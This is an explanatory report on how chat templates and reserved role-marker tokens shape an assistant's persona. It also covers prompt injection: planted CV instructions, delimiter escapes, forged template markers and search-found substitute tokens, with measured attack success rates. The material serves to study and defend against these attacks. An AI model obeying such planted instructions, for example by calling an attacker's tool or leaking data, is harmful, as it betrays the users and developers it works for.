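# Why chat formatting does not fully separate an AI assistant's persona from raw text continuation

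## How a conversation becomes one string of tokens

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. Software turns the conversation into a single sequence for the network to extend. The sequence contains the company's standing instructions, the user's messages, the assistant's replies and, in newer products, the results of any web searches or programs the assistant runs, with short markers in between to show who is speaking. This report examines how far those markers separate the assistant's own voice, and the instructions it should follow, from the rest of the text. Assistants sometimes mix these up, for example by continuing a user's sentence instead of answering it, or by following an order that a stranger left on a web page.

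### Tokens, base models and post-training

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The network represents each entry as a vector, which in gpt-oss is a list of 2,880 numbers learned during training. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. Software picks one entry, adds it to the end and runs the network again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds.

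Training starts with a very large collection of documents: web pages, books, code. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a paper on a new network design, gives the standard objective. For one document of $S$ tokens it comes to

$$\mathcal{L}_{PT} = -\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{t=1}^{S-1} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})$$

where $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If that probability was one half, the position adds 0.69 to the sum; if it was one in a hundred, 4.6. Training changes the network's weights to bring the average down, and every token after the first counts equally, whoever wrote it. The result is a base model. Give it a question and it writes whatever would plausibly follow that question in a document, which may be an answer and may be four more questions from the same exam. That behaviour is raw text continuation.

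Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Its first stage usually keeps the same objective and changes the material to dialogues, with one further alteration. Developers attach a mask $m$ to the sequence, equal to 1 where a token belongs to an assistant turn and 0 where it belongs to anyone else:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT} = -\frac{1}{\sum_t m_{t+1}}\sum_{t} m_{t+1}\,\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})$$

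The user's words stay in the sequence and affect the prediction of the reply, but training doesn't score the model's predictions of the user's words themselves. The technical report for *Motif 3* (2026), a large model, describes this masking. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) applies it to 30,395 recorded sessions of tool use, keeping the tools' outputs as context but excluding them from the loss. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), which presents a small chat model for the Luganda language, gives the usual reason for masking, which is to avoid using the model's capacity to predict user prompts. The practice is common but not universal; Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to building language models, says "many training pipelines" use it. Some developers, including OpenAI for gpt-oss, then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole attempts at a task and training strengthens the ones that earn a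 reward.

Because of the mask, this stage of post-training never directly corrects what the model would write in the user's place. Those predictions still shift, since the same weights also produce the assistant's turns, but the model's direct training on how other people's text continues comes from pretraining. The dialogues teach the model an assistant persona, the character whose turns it learns to write, and those turns make up only part of the sequence.

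### One conversation, piece by piece

The software around the model stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. In a three-message conversation, for example, the system message, which holds standing instructions, might be "Answer in one sentence." The user message might be "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" The assistant message, once the model has generated it, might be "The green pigment breaks down and the yellow ones show."

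A chat template is the rule that turns such a list into one string. ChatML, short for Chat Markup Language, is an early, simple template that OpenAI devised for the models behind ChatGPT. *openai's chat markup language* (edwardzjl, 2023) preserves a copy of the company's note on it. ChatML uses two reserved tokens, which are vocabulary entries that exist only for control purposes. One opens each message and the other closes it. A ChatML-style template turns the example into the following pieces, which the model receives joined end to end.

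| No. | Piece | Kind | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens a message | reserved token | template |
| 2 | the word "system", a line break, "Answer in one sentence." | ordinary text | template, then developer |
| 3 | marker that closes a message | reserved token | template |
| 4 | line break | ordinary text | template |
| 5 | marker that opens a message | reserved token | template |
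| 6 | the word "user", a line break, "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" | ordinary text | template, then user |
| 7 | marker that closes a message | reserved token | template |
| 8 | line break | ordinary text | template |
| 9 | marker that opens a message | reserved token | template |
| 10 | the word "assistant", a line break | ordinary text | template |
| 11 | "The green pigment breaks down and the yellow ones show." | ordinary text | model |
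| 12 | marker that closes a message | reserved token | model |

The tokenizer turns all this into a sequence of roughly forty integers. The reserved tokens mark only where a message begins and ends. The speaker's name is an ordinary word, made of the same tokens as the word "user" in a software manual. In this format, only that word, placed just after a reserved token, formally distinguishes a developer's instruction from a user's remark.

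Generation starts after piece 10. The software renders the system and user messages, adds the opening of an assistant message, and passes the unfinished string to the network. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, from the documentation for a widely used library of open models, describes a setting that adds this opening and warns that without the opening, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

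Piece 12, the closing marker, ends the turn. Like any other token, it has some probability of coming next at every step, and post-training has made that probability high where a reply is complete. This is why Raschka advises including the end token in the training loss along with the words of the reply. When the token appears, the software stops running the network, which cannot stop on its own. If the network ran again, it would compute probabilities for what follows a finished assistant turn, which in the training dialogues is often a message from the user.

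The software can also write the first words of piece 11 itself. In an example from Hugging Face, a developer who wants structured data supplies the opening characters of a record, and the model completes it. OpenAI also lets developers send "assistant" messages that no model produced, according to its Model Spec (2025), the public document on how its models should behave. The model therefore may not have written the words that follow an assistant marker in the string.

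### Plain labels and reserved tokens

Chat templates don't need reserved tokens. A developer can write "Human:" before each question and "Assistant:" before each answer and train on that. *Pearl-Chat* uses a similar format, with the plain label "Omuyambi:" before the assistant's replies. Base models are trained on interviews, play scripts and forum threads that contain labels like these, so they can already continue such text to some extent. But anyone can type the labels, and a user who writes "Assistant:" in the middle of a message adds the same tokens to the sequence as the template would.

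A reserved token closes that gap if the software handles it properly. The token has its own number, which the program should insert only when the template calls for it. If a user types the characters that spell the marker, the program should split them into ordinary tokens. If the program instead builds the whole conversation as plain text and then tokenizes it, the typed characters become the real marker. OpenAI's note on ChatML calls this method unsafe and compares it to SQL injection. The company also hoped that explicit markers would eventually help solve the wider problem of planted instructions.

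The reserved token has no built-in meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes role markers as structural delimiters that the model learns to parse, and this learning is specific to each model. Hugging Face shows two assistants that different developers made from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One assistant's format brackets the user's messages and puts nothing in front of the assistant's, while the other's puts a marker before each speaker's messages. Hugging Face warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. OpenAI similarly tells developers that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" outside its own format. The markers have these effects because training tied certain behaviour to certain vectors, in the same way that it tied French words to French grammar.

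### Tools, reasoning and rank

An agent is an assistant that acts through other programs, so its conversations need more kinds of message. In OpenAI's scheme, the assistant writes a message addressed to a tool, such as a city's name sent to a weather service. The software runs the tool, appends the result as a new message with the role "tool", and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, has its own markers.

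The gpt-oss format, harmony, accommodates all this with extra reserved tokens and with separate "channels" for reasoning, tool calls and answers that the user will see. The model produces role markers as well as receiving them. In the model card's example, it reasons briefly, closes that message, opens another, writes the word "assistant" and then calls the weather tool.

The model is also supposed to give each role's text a certain weight. The table combines OpenAI's Model Spec with what *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) says the markers should convey.

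| Role | Source of the text | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|
| System | the company that provides the model | overrides developers and users |
| Developer | the business that builds an application on the model | overrides users |
| User | the person typing | the assistant should comply unless a higher role forbids it |
| Assistant | the model's earlier replies | gives no orders; the model should treat it as its own words |
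| Reasoning | the model's chain of thought | the model should trust it and act on its conclusions |
| Tool | web pages, files, program output | information to use, with no right to command |

The roles and their ranking vary between sources. In the Model Spec, assistant and tool messages share the bottom rank, "No Authority", while the gpt-oss card ranks assistant text above tool text. Older formats have no developer role, so the system message carries the developer's instructions, as in the example about leaves. Some also have no separate role for tools. A sample conversation in Volcengine's *ChatML vs Harmony* puts a weather report between a pair of tags inside a user turn, so the outermost marker around the report is the one for a person.

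The rule for tools also has exceptions. Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program by following its manual. The manual arrives as tool output and consists entirely of instructions, so the agent cannot do the task if it ignores them. In October 2025, OpenAI allowed models to treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority in some cases, where this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). The notes on the August 2026 revision mention no change to the ranks. Correct behaviour therefore depends both on the marker around a sentence and on what someone with more authority asked for earlier in the string.

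This ranking is a policy that developers try to train the model to follow, and the template does not encode it. A reserved token is a number, and the number does not make the text after it more or less binding. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as an account of intended behaviour that deliberately avoids details such as token formats, and acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully conform to it.

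### Prompt injection, and the puzzle

When the policy fails, the model may obey text from a low-authority source as if it came from a higher one. This is called prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. David C's article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks an AI assistant to score whether each CV meets the requirements. One applicant has hidden a line in the CV that tells the system to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate. If the assistant recommends an interview because of that line, it has obeyed text that it was only supposed to assess.

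The recruiter's software stores the instruction in one field and the CV in another, so the program that builds the string has a record of which characters came from where. The network receives only the row of integers, without that record. It turns each integer into a vector and passes all the vectors through the same layers with the same weights. At each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw on the positions before it. In gpt-oss, a router sends each token to four of many small sub-networks, but the router works from the token's current vector and has no separate input for the role. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The same computation can predict the user's next word at every point in the user's message, though the software doesn't use those predictions.

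A network that applies the same operation to every token can still process the same sentence differently in different places, because attention carries information from the markers to the words after them. Language models handle quotation marks this way, and they seldom confuse a novelist with a character. Role markers could work at least as well as quotation marks, or much worse, depending on what the model has learned, which the format of the string doesn't determine.

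## The case that role markers can form a boundary

In an early 2023 note on ChatML, OpenAI argued that the format's role markers show the model where each piece of text came from. This offered a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", because the model could distinguish a developer's instructions from a user's. For that to work, outsiders must be unable to write markers, and the model must give the text after each marker the weight its role deserves. Ordinary software can meet the first requirement, but the second depends on training. OpenAI acknowledged in the same note that it had trained on only a few system messages, so its models gave much more weight to user examples.

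### Why ordinary delimiters fail

A developer who doesn't trust a piece of text can put it between quotation marks or backticks and tell the model to treat everything inside as material to work on. A 2023 video course made in partnership with OpenAI recommended this. Its example was a prompt for ChatGPT to summarize a passage between triple backticks, where the passage contained an instruction to write a poem about panda bears instead. The programmer Simon Willison ran the example in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection* (2023) and got a summary, as the course promised. Willison then added backticks to the passage, which closed the quotation early, and got the poem.

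An application can defend against that by stripping backticks from the input, or by using a random string that nobody can guess as the delimiter. Willison got past these defenses too, with a passage that contained no delimiters. It included a summary, as if the model had already finished the job, followed by a new request. He argued that the difference between instructions and input disappears once both are part of the same list of integers.

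Only the first of these attacks is a forgery, and any delimiter that outsiders cannot write would stop it. The second succeeds because the model gives the delimiter too little weight, and a reserved token looks like an improvement here too. Backticks appear all over the web around code and quotations, sometimes unclosed, and nothing in that text teaches a model that it shouldn't follow an order between them. A reserved token rarely appears in ordinary documents. The model sees it mainly in post-training, where it marks the actual start or end of a turn, so the training signal is unusually clean.

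### Keeping outsiders from writing the markers

All this assumes that ordinary input can't produce the reserved token. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, warned that many tokenizers look for the text of such tokens in any input, and, like OpenAI, compared the weakness to SQL injection. Willison (2024) relayed the warning in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, with an example from Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini. The marker that opens an assistant turn in that model is token 32001. If a user types the same characters, the tokenizer can produce either token 32001 or six ordinary tokens, depending on one setting. Hugging Face added that setting to its library in August 2023, but developers have to switch it on.

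Not every system stops typed markers from becoming reserved tokens. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six typed markers on one version of vLLM, a common program for running open models. All six reached the model as reserved tokens, whether they came from a user's message or a tool's output.

Companies that run the model themselves can do better, because their customers never build the string. A customer sends a list of messages through an API, an interface for other programs, and the company's software adds the markers. People who use gpt-oss through a provider get the harmony format this way. OpenAI also supplies a library that turns the list of messages directly into token numbers. According to the cloud company Modal, harmony has reserved tokens for the start and end of a message, for the border between its header and its content, and for a tool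 call. The role is still an ordinary word in the header, as it was in ChatML. An outsider can type the word "developer" but, if the software works correctly, cannot place it between the two reserved tokens that mark a header. Some hosted APIs also reject user content that contains the text of a marker.

Anthropic's role boundary was weaker at first. In Claude 2.1, the system prompt was whatever came before the first "Human:", and Willison wrote in *Claude* that relying on such phrases raised serious red flags about prompt injection. Requests now consist of structured messages, and the server checks their order. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a developer can add a system instruction partway through a conversation, but normally only after a user turn, and any turn that follows it must be the assistant's. The server rejects requests that put the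 instruction elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* tells developers to deliver emails, web pages and other outside material only as tool results. It also advises encoding the material as JSON, a data format that puts a backslash before each quotation mark inside the text, so that an attacker cannot end the quotation early. A newer version of Anthropic's guidance adds that this makes it "unambiguous that this is data, not a directive". That is true for a program that parses JSON. For the model, the encoding removes the forged-backtick problem but does not prevent Willison's second attack.

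An outsider might also want to write the assistant's words. Anthropic used to let developers do this with Claude by supplying the opening of a reply, which is called prefilling. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called prefilling a powerful technique and suggested it for setting the format of an answer or keeping Claude in character. Anthropic has since ended it on its newer models, beginning with the Claude 4.6 generation. A developer who tried it on Claude Opus 4.7 through another company's service got an error saying that the conversation must end with a user message (posted by cormierjohn in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*). Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the same restriction for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and warn that prefilling can fail on Haiku 5.5, released in October. OpenAI's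 ChatML note had already ruled out completing partial messages in 2023. Nobody can forbid prefilling on open models, because whoever runs the model builds the string.

Ending prefilling gives only narrow protection, because developers can still send complete assistant turns as part of the history. An application that accepts a history from untrusted sources can therefore pass forged turns to the model. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, warns that forged tool results in such a history still reach the model even after the application has removed a dangerous tool call from the end.

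Anthropic's check on its models' reasoning shows that a provider can verify where part of a conversation came from. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a block of reasoning that a developer sends back to certain models is valid only if the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages are unchanged. Otherwise the server rejects the request or drops the block. Anthropic has linked the phased introduction of this check to distillation, the practice of training another model on Claude's output, and not to prompt injection (its support pages explain the timing).

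### What a forged marker achieves

If role markers had little effect on the model, forging them would not help an attacker. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured the effect of forged markers with two standard tests. InjecAgent gives an agent a tool result containing a planted instruction and checks whether the agent calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo has the agent complete whole tasks, such as booking travel or paying a bill, and checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. In both, the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the planted instruction.

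Chang and colleagues planted each instruction once as plain text and once inside a forged copy of the model's own chat template. On AgentDojo, the plain instructions succeeded 5.18% of the time on average across six open models, and the forged templates 32.05%. On InjecAgent, the averages were 15.13% for plain instructions and 45.90% for forged templates. With GLM-4.5, the plain instruction never worked on InjecAgent, while the forged one worked 57.3% of the time. Grok-2's success rate barely changed, from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest that its template, which has only a light separator between speakers, gives an attacker less to imitate.

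This evidence reflects badly on current software but gives some support to the idea that role markers can form a boundary. The models give weight to their own markers, and some respond very little to those of other models. When Chang and colleagues attacked GLM-4.5 with the templates of six other models, no template succeeded in more than 0.3% of InjecAgent cases. A developer who could keep the real markers out of tool results might therefore remove most of the danger.

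Other results from the same experiments suggest the opposite. The forgeries also worked on closed models whose templates are secret. On InjecAgent, GPT-4o followed 9.6% of plain instructions and 31.7% of those written in the template of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. That template's markers are presumably not reserved tokens in GPT-4o, so looking like role markers may have been enough. On three open models, forgeries still worked better than plain instructions when a tenth of the template's characters were altered. Wrapping tool results in extra delimiters didn't stop the forgeries. On the two models that Chang and colleagues tested, forged templates succeeded more often with that defence in place than plain instructions did without it.

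All these comparisons change both the marker's characters and the tokens the model receives, so they can't show whether a reserved token has an effect of its own. Testing that would require changing the tokens while keeping the text the same.

### The same text in two encodings

Zhan and colleagues did this in September 2026. They used four open models from different developers: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B. The attacker in their experiment controls the text of one tool result and nothing else. That text contains a forged end to the tool's message and a forged system message with the planted instruction. The researchers prepared each case in four ways:

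- **Reserved:** the forged markers reach the model as reserved tokens.
- **Split:** the same characters reach it as ordinary tokens.
- **Matched:** the markers stay reserved, and the researchers break up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the total number of tokens equals that of Split.
- **Plain:** the instruction has no template markers, only labels such as "System:".

The first three decode to exactly the same text. Matched is there because spelling out the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and an unusual run of tokens can change a model's behaviour by itself. The measure of interest is

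$$\Delta = \text{success rate}_{\text{Matched}} - \text{success rate}_{\text{Split}}$$

which compares two prompts with the same text and the same length that differ in whether the markers are reserved.

One kind of attack makes the agent do something harmful and the other makes it leak data, which gives eight combinations of model and attack. The researchers ran 400 cases for each combination, three to five times under every encoding. Because each case appears under both encodings, they could compare the number of cases where the attack worked only with reserved markers to the number where it worked only without them. The two numbers should be about equal if the encoding made no difference. The researchers accepted a gap only if the difference between these numbers was statistically significant in every run. The table gives attack success rates in percent and the gap in percentage points.

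| Model | Attack | Reserved | Matched | Split | Plain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | harm | 84.8 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data theft | 90.9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | harm | 98.2 | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data theft | 99.5 | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | harm | 71.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | data theft | 92.3 | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
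| Seed-OSS-36B | harm | 85.0 | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data theft | 76.9 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |

On three of the four models, the change of encoding removes 39 to 66 points. The extra tokens explain almost none of this, since Matched stays within 1.7 points of Reserved everywhere. Their position also matters little. Moving them right next to a marker noticeably shrank the gap only on Llama, where it stayed above 40 points. On Llama and Seed-OSS, a spelled-out marker even did worse than a plain label.

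Qwen3-8B is the exception, with a gap of 8 points for one attack and a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero for the other. On this model, the forgery works mostly through its text. Capitalizing the first letter of each spelled-out marker, which leaves the number of tokens unchanged, reduced the attack's success by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and by less than 10 on the other models. The larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18 points on the harm attack.

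Deng and colleagues had earlier found almost no effect on Qwen3-8B. When they split the markers into single characters, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced this result but point out that the measure is insensitive, because it scores a single step at which the model was already almost certain. When they let the model write its whole response, the same split lowered the attack's success rate by 54 percentage points.

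The gap also appears in complete tasks, though it is smaller in absolute terms because the attacks succeed less often there. Over 409 AgentDojo cases, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. On the banking tasks with Llama, spelling out the markers cut attack success from 22.5% to 6.7%. The defence does not seem to reduce task completion. On 57 tasks with no attack, agents completed 69.0% with it and 64.9% without it, a difference within the noise.

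The column for plain instructions covers attacks that forged no template markers and left the genuine ones around the tool result in place. GLM-4.5 obeyed none of the planted orders to do harm, as we would expect if the markers formed a working boundary. Llama obeyed about half of them. Preventing outsiders from forging markers is therefore enough for some models and some attacks. For others, the second requirement, that the model give a tool's text its proper weight, is not met.

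### Where the marker's force comes from

Zhan and colleagues also tested whether the forged markers' effect comes from one particular reserved token or from the vector that represents it. In 510 cases of the harm attack, they kept the token sequence unchanged and replaced only the vectors at the forged markers' positions. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Vector at the marker's position | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
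|---|---|---|
| the marker's own | 84.1 | 98.2 |
| that of another reserved token | 86.9 | 96.1 |
| that of the nearest ordinary token | 78.2 | 98.4 |
| average of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker | 76.9 | 58.4 |
| for comparison: marker spelled out in ordinary tokens | 78.2 | 39.8 |

On Llama, an ordinary token's vector works well in place of the role marker's if the two are close. On Qwen3-8B, even the nearest ordinary token's vector doesn't work, but it isn't close to the marker's. Their cosine similarity is only 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated.

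The second row is more surprising because the attack kept nearly all its strength even though neither substitute token opens a system message. The substitute on Qwen marks the end of a text, and the one on Llama marks calls to built-in tools. The researchers also replaced "system" with "user" in the forged message, and the gap changed by less than three points on these two models. Both results suggest that the models learned a fairly crude rule, roughly that a new turn is starting and may contain instructions. OpenAI's 2023 claim was more ambitious because it depended on the model distinguishing between sources of instructions.

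Post-training appears to produce this response. Base models don't end their turns, so the researchers could not count tool calls. Instead, they tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 200 cases each, comparing the scores each model gave to the attacker's tool and the user's tool as the next thing to write. They then calculated how much more a reserved marker shifted the difference between those scores in the attacker's favour than a spelled-out marker did. For Qwen3-1.7B, the shift was 0.15 in the base model and 7.82 after post-training. The scores are logarithmic, so a shift of 7.82 multiplies the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's by about 2,500. The changes were smaller for Qwen3-8B, from −0.46 to 0.68, and Seed-OSS-36B, from −2.60 to 0.33. The reserved marker therefore raised the attacker's odds in all three post-trained models, but in the base models it either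 barely raised them or lowered them.

Qwen3-8B normally writes out a chain of thought before it acts. When the researchers switched this off, the attack with reserved markers worked slightly better, but the success rate of the spelled-out version fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, widening the gap from 8 points to 50. The researchers interpret this as a sign that a reserved marker makes the model act on the planted instruction immediately, whereas with ordinary tokens the model has to infer from the text that a new turn has begun, and reasoning helps it do so. The data fit that interpretation, but without reasoning, the share of spelled-out cases in which the model called no tool at all also rose from 25% to 64%, so part of the drop may come from the model failing to act rather than recognizing a forgery. Under either explanation, text that looks like a marker can fool a model that reasons, even after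 the software has removed the special token.

### Attacks that need no reserved tokens

These results suggest a defence: encode all outside text as ordinary tokens. Hugging Face's setting is meant to do that, but it covers only the tokens that a model's configuration file declares as special. Many developers declare their role markers this way but leave out the markers for tool calls and tool results, which surround text that strangers can write. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face and found that 33 of their 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, used by 255 of the models, left such tokens uncovered. A forgery built only from uncovered tokens was a weaker attack than a fake system message, but it still gained 9 to 20 points when those tokens were encoded as reserved tokens instead of ordinary ones.

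Some tokenizers produce reserved tokens from outside text, a bug that developers can fix. Researchers describe an encoder that never does this, and when they ran it on 545 ordinary tool outputs from AgentDojo, it changed nothing. Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss don't have the bug.

An attacker who knows about the defence poses a more serious problem. For each model, Zhan and colleagues generated between 115 and 133 replacements for the markers, none containing a reserved token. They chose the replacement that worked best on a separate set of cases and tested it on new cases. The table shows the attacker's best success rate in percent for the harm attack without the defence, against the defence using six simple respellings chosen in advance, and against the defence using the replacement found by the search.

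| Model | No defence | Defence, six respellings | Defence, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |

The defence removes 45 to 52 points on three of the models when the attacker only respells the markers, but only 2 to 12 when the attacker searches for a replacement. On those three models, the replacement that worked best was an ordinary token whose vector lies near the marker's, as expected from the vector swaps on Llama. Such a token need not resemble a chat template, so a filter for suspicious characters would find little.

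To run the search, an attacker must know the model's vectors, which are public for open models but secret for Claude or GPT, and must be able to test candidates. The experiment did not cover services that accept only text. A defence that forces attackers to do this much work has some value, particularly for a company that keeps its model private. But Chang and colleagues found that templates borrowed from open models often work on closed ones, so secrecy offers little protection.

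The software can guarantee that no outsider produced token 32001, but not that the model will react only to that token. The model uses the token's number, which outsiders cannot forge, only to look up a vector. Its reaction depends on the vector, and other vectors can trigger the same reaction. Training associated the marker with a new turn, but it set no sharp cutoff between vectors that trigger this association and vectors that don't.

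Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to resist instructions planted in tool results. According to Anthropic, a side effect is that these models can also mistake a genuine system message for untrusted text and ignore it if it comes directly after a tool result. This can happen even though the server accepts the message, which has the right role and is in a permitted position. Anthropic therefore advises developers who want to pass on something the user typed in the meantime to put it in a user message instead.

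## The case that the assistant is a character in a continued text

Since 2021, a number of researchers have argued that language models treat all text as evidence about what kind of document they are continuing. On this view, the chat template is part of that evidence, and the assistant is a character in the document. The template's evidence is usually overwhelming, so the model writes the assistant's lines, but other text can outweigh it. A model that sometimes ignores a genuine system message after a tool result, even where the server allows one, behaves as if the role marker were one piece of evidence among several instead of a firm boundary.

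### An assistant made from a prompt

Developers can make a base model act as an assistant without post-training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic placed 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's first message. They used models of up to 52 billion parameters. In each conversation, a person asks for help and a polite, accurate assistant provides it. The base model then continued the text with replies in the same style.

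The format used plain labels for the speakers. When the model had finished the assistant's answer, it wrote "Human:", the start of the other speaker's next line, and the software took this as the signal to stop. Askell and colleagues left completely unprompted models out of their tests with human raters because such models would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or produce the stop signal.

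The prompt also conveyed a character. None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour, and the larger ones did better on tests of harmlessness. Askell and colleagues attributed this to the "personality" that the prompt gave the model. A base model's training documents describe many polite, careful people, who rarely help with dangerous requests.

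A prompt and further training change a model in different ways. Suppose the text is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has the list as its prompt will almost certainly write 64 next. If developers train the model on the list instead, it won't open with 64, though it will pick up the counting quickly once someone starts. In the paper's notation, a prompt $C$ gives $P(X \mid C)$, the probability of a text $X$ after that prompt, while training changes $P(X)$ itself. Askell and colleagues combined the two in a method that they called context distillation. They trained a new model, which never saw the prompt, to make the predictions that the original model made with it:

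$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the new one, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart their predictions are. The new model behaved much like the prompted one, though raters preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time. In this case, at least, training an assistant amounted to building the prompt into the model permanently.

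### Inferring the author

Different authors continue the same opening in different ways, so a good text predictor has to infer who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia in which each article was a list of ten statements by a single author. A-type authors chose from one set of statements, B-type authors from another, and O-type authors from both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels.

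A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. If each statement is one token and the two sets of statements are the same size with no overlap, that is about the highest accuracy possible. An O-type author picks five statements in a row from the same set one time in 16, which makes the article look A-type or B-type. A third of the authors are O-type, so even a perfect classifier would get one article in 48 wrong, or about 2%. The inferred author also affected what the network wrote. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, 89% of its output was A-type.

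The standard way to write this uses $x$ for the text so far, $y$ for a possible continuation, and $z$ for the kind of document or speaker:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the probability of each kind of document, given the text so far. The second is the probability of the continuation in a document of that kind. In the encyclopedia, an article that opens with an A statement can't have a B-type author and is twice as likely to have an A-type author as an O-type one. The next statement therefore comes from set A with probability $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6}$. In a chat, $z$ might be a real conversation with an AI assistant, a novel that contains one, or a program that produces one. *R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on choosing personas for a task, uses a close variant of this formula with an integral instead of a sum.

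The equation holds for any probability distribution and any way of sorting documents into kinds, so it isn't evidence that real networks compute something like these two factors, or that post-training mostly changes the first. Those claims need separate evidence. Andreas's network supports the claim about computation in a toy world. Real models are messier, and Andreas opens the paper with a sample in which GPT-3 contradicts itself within a few sentences.

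### Simulators and role-play

The pseudonymous writer janus gave this picture its best-known name in the essay "Simulators". According to *Janus' Simulators*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the essay appeared in September 2022, just before ChatGPT. Theorists had spent years debating designs for advanced AI, such as an oracle that answers questions, and janus argued that GPT models fitted none of them. In this account, the model is a simulator and the characters in its text are simulacra. The model can predict a villain's lines as readily as a hero's without sharing the aims of either.

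Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied the idea to chatbots. They compared the hidden prompt to the opening of a play, with a preamble that sets the scene, some sample dialogue, and a name and colon before each speech. The software removes these cues before the user sees the reply. Every exchange adds to the script, so a user can gradually change the chatbot's role, on purpose or by accident.

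Shanahan and colleagues used the game of 20 questions to explain why the model need not have settled on one character. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up, and asks for the answer. The chatbot will name an object that fits its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never picked one. They think of the chatbot's character similarly, as a set of possibilities that the conversation narrows, which corresponds to $P(z \mid x)$ in the equation. They noted that a hidden monologue, much like today's chains of thought, would let a chatbot write an object down and stick to it.

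Shanahan and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". If they are right, an assistant that lapses into raw text continuation has started continuing a different kind of document rather than revealed a hidden speaker.

In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) pointed out that the assistant is an odd character to simulate. According to a summary in *Jan's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that the earliest training data contained no helpful AI assistants, and that the system message and post-training only lightly constrained what one would be like. A model had to get the missing details from elsewhere. Later models could draw on web text about earlier ones, including articles about chatbots and presumably a great many programs that send messages to them.

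### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which Anthropic published in February, developed these ideas into a theory of post-trained assistants. In the theory's formal statement, pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about what an AI assistant might be like. Each post-training example is evidence that raises the weight of the hypotheses under which the assistant would have given that answer and lowers the weight of the others. The result is still a distribution, which the conversation can shift further.

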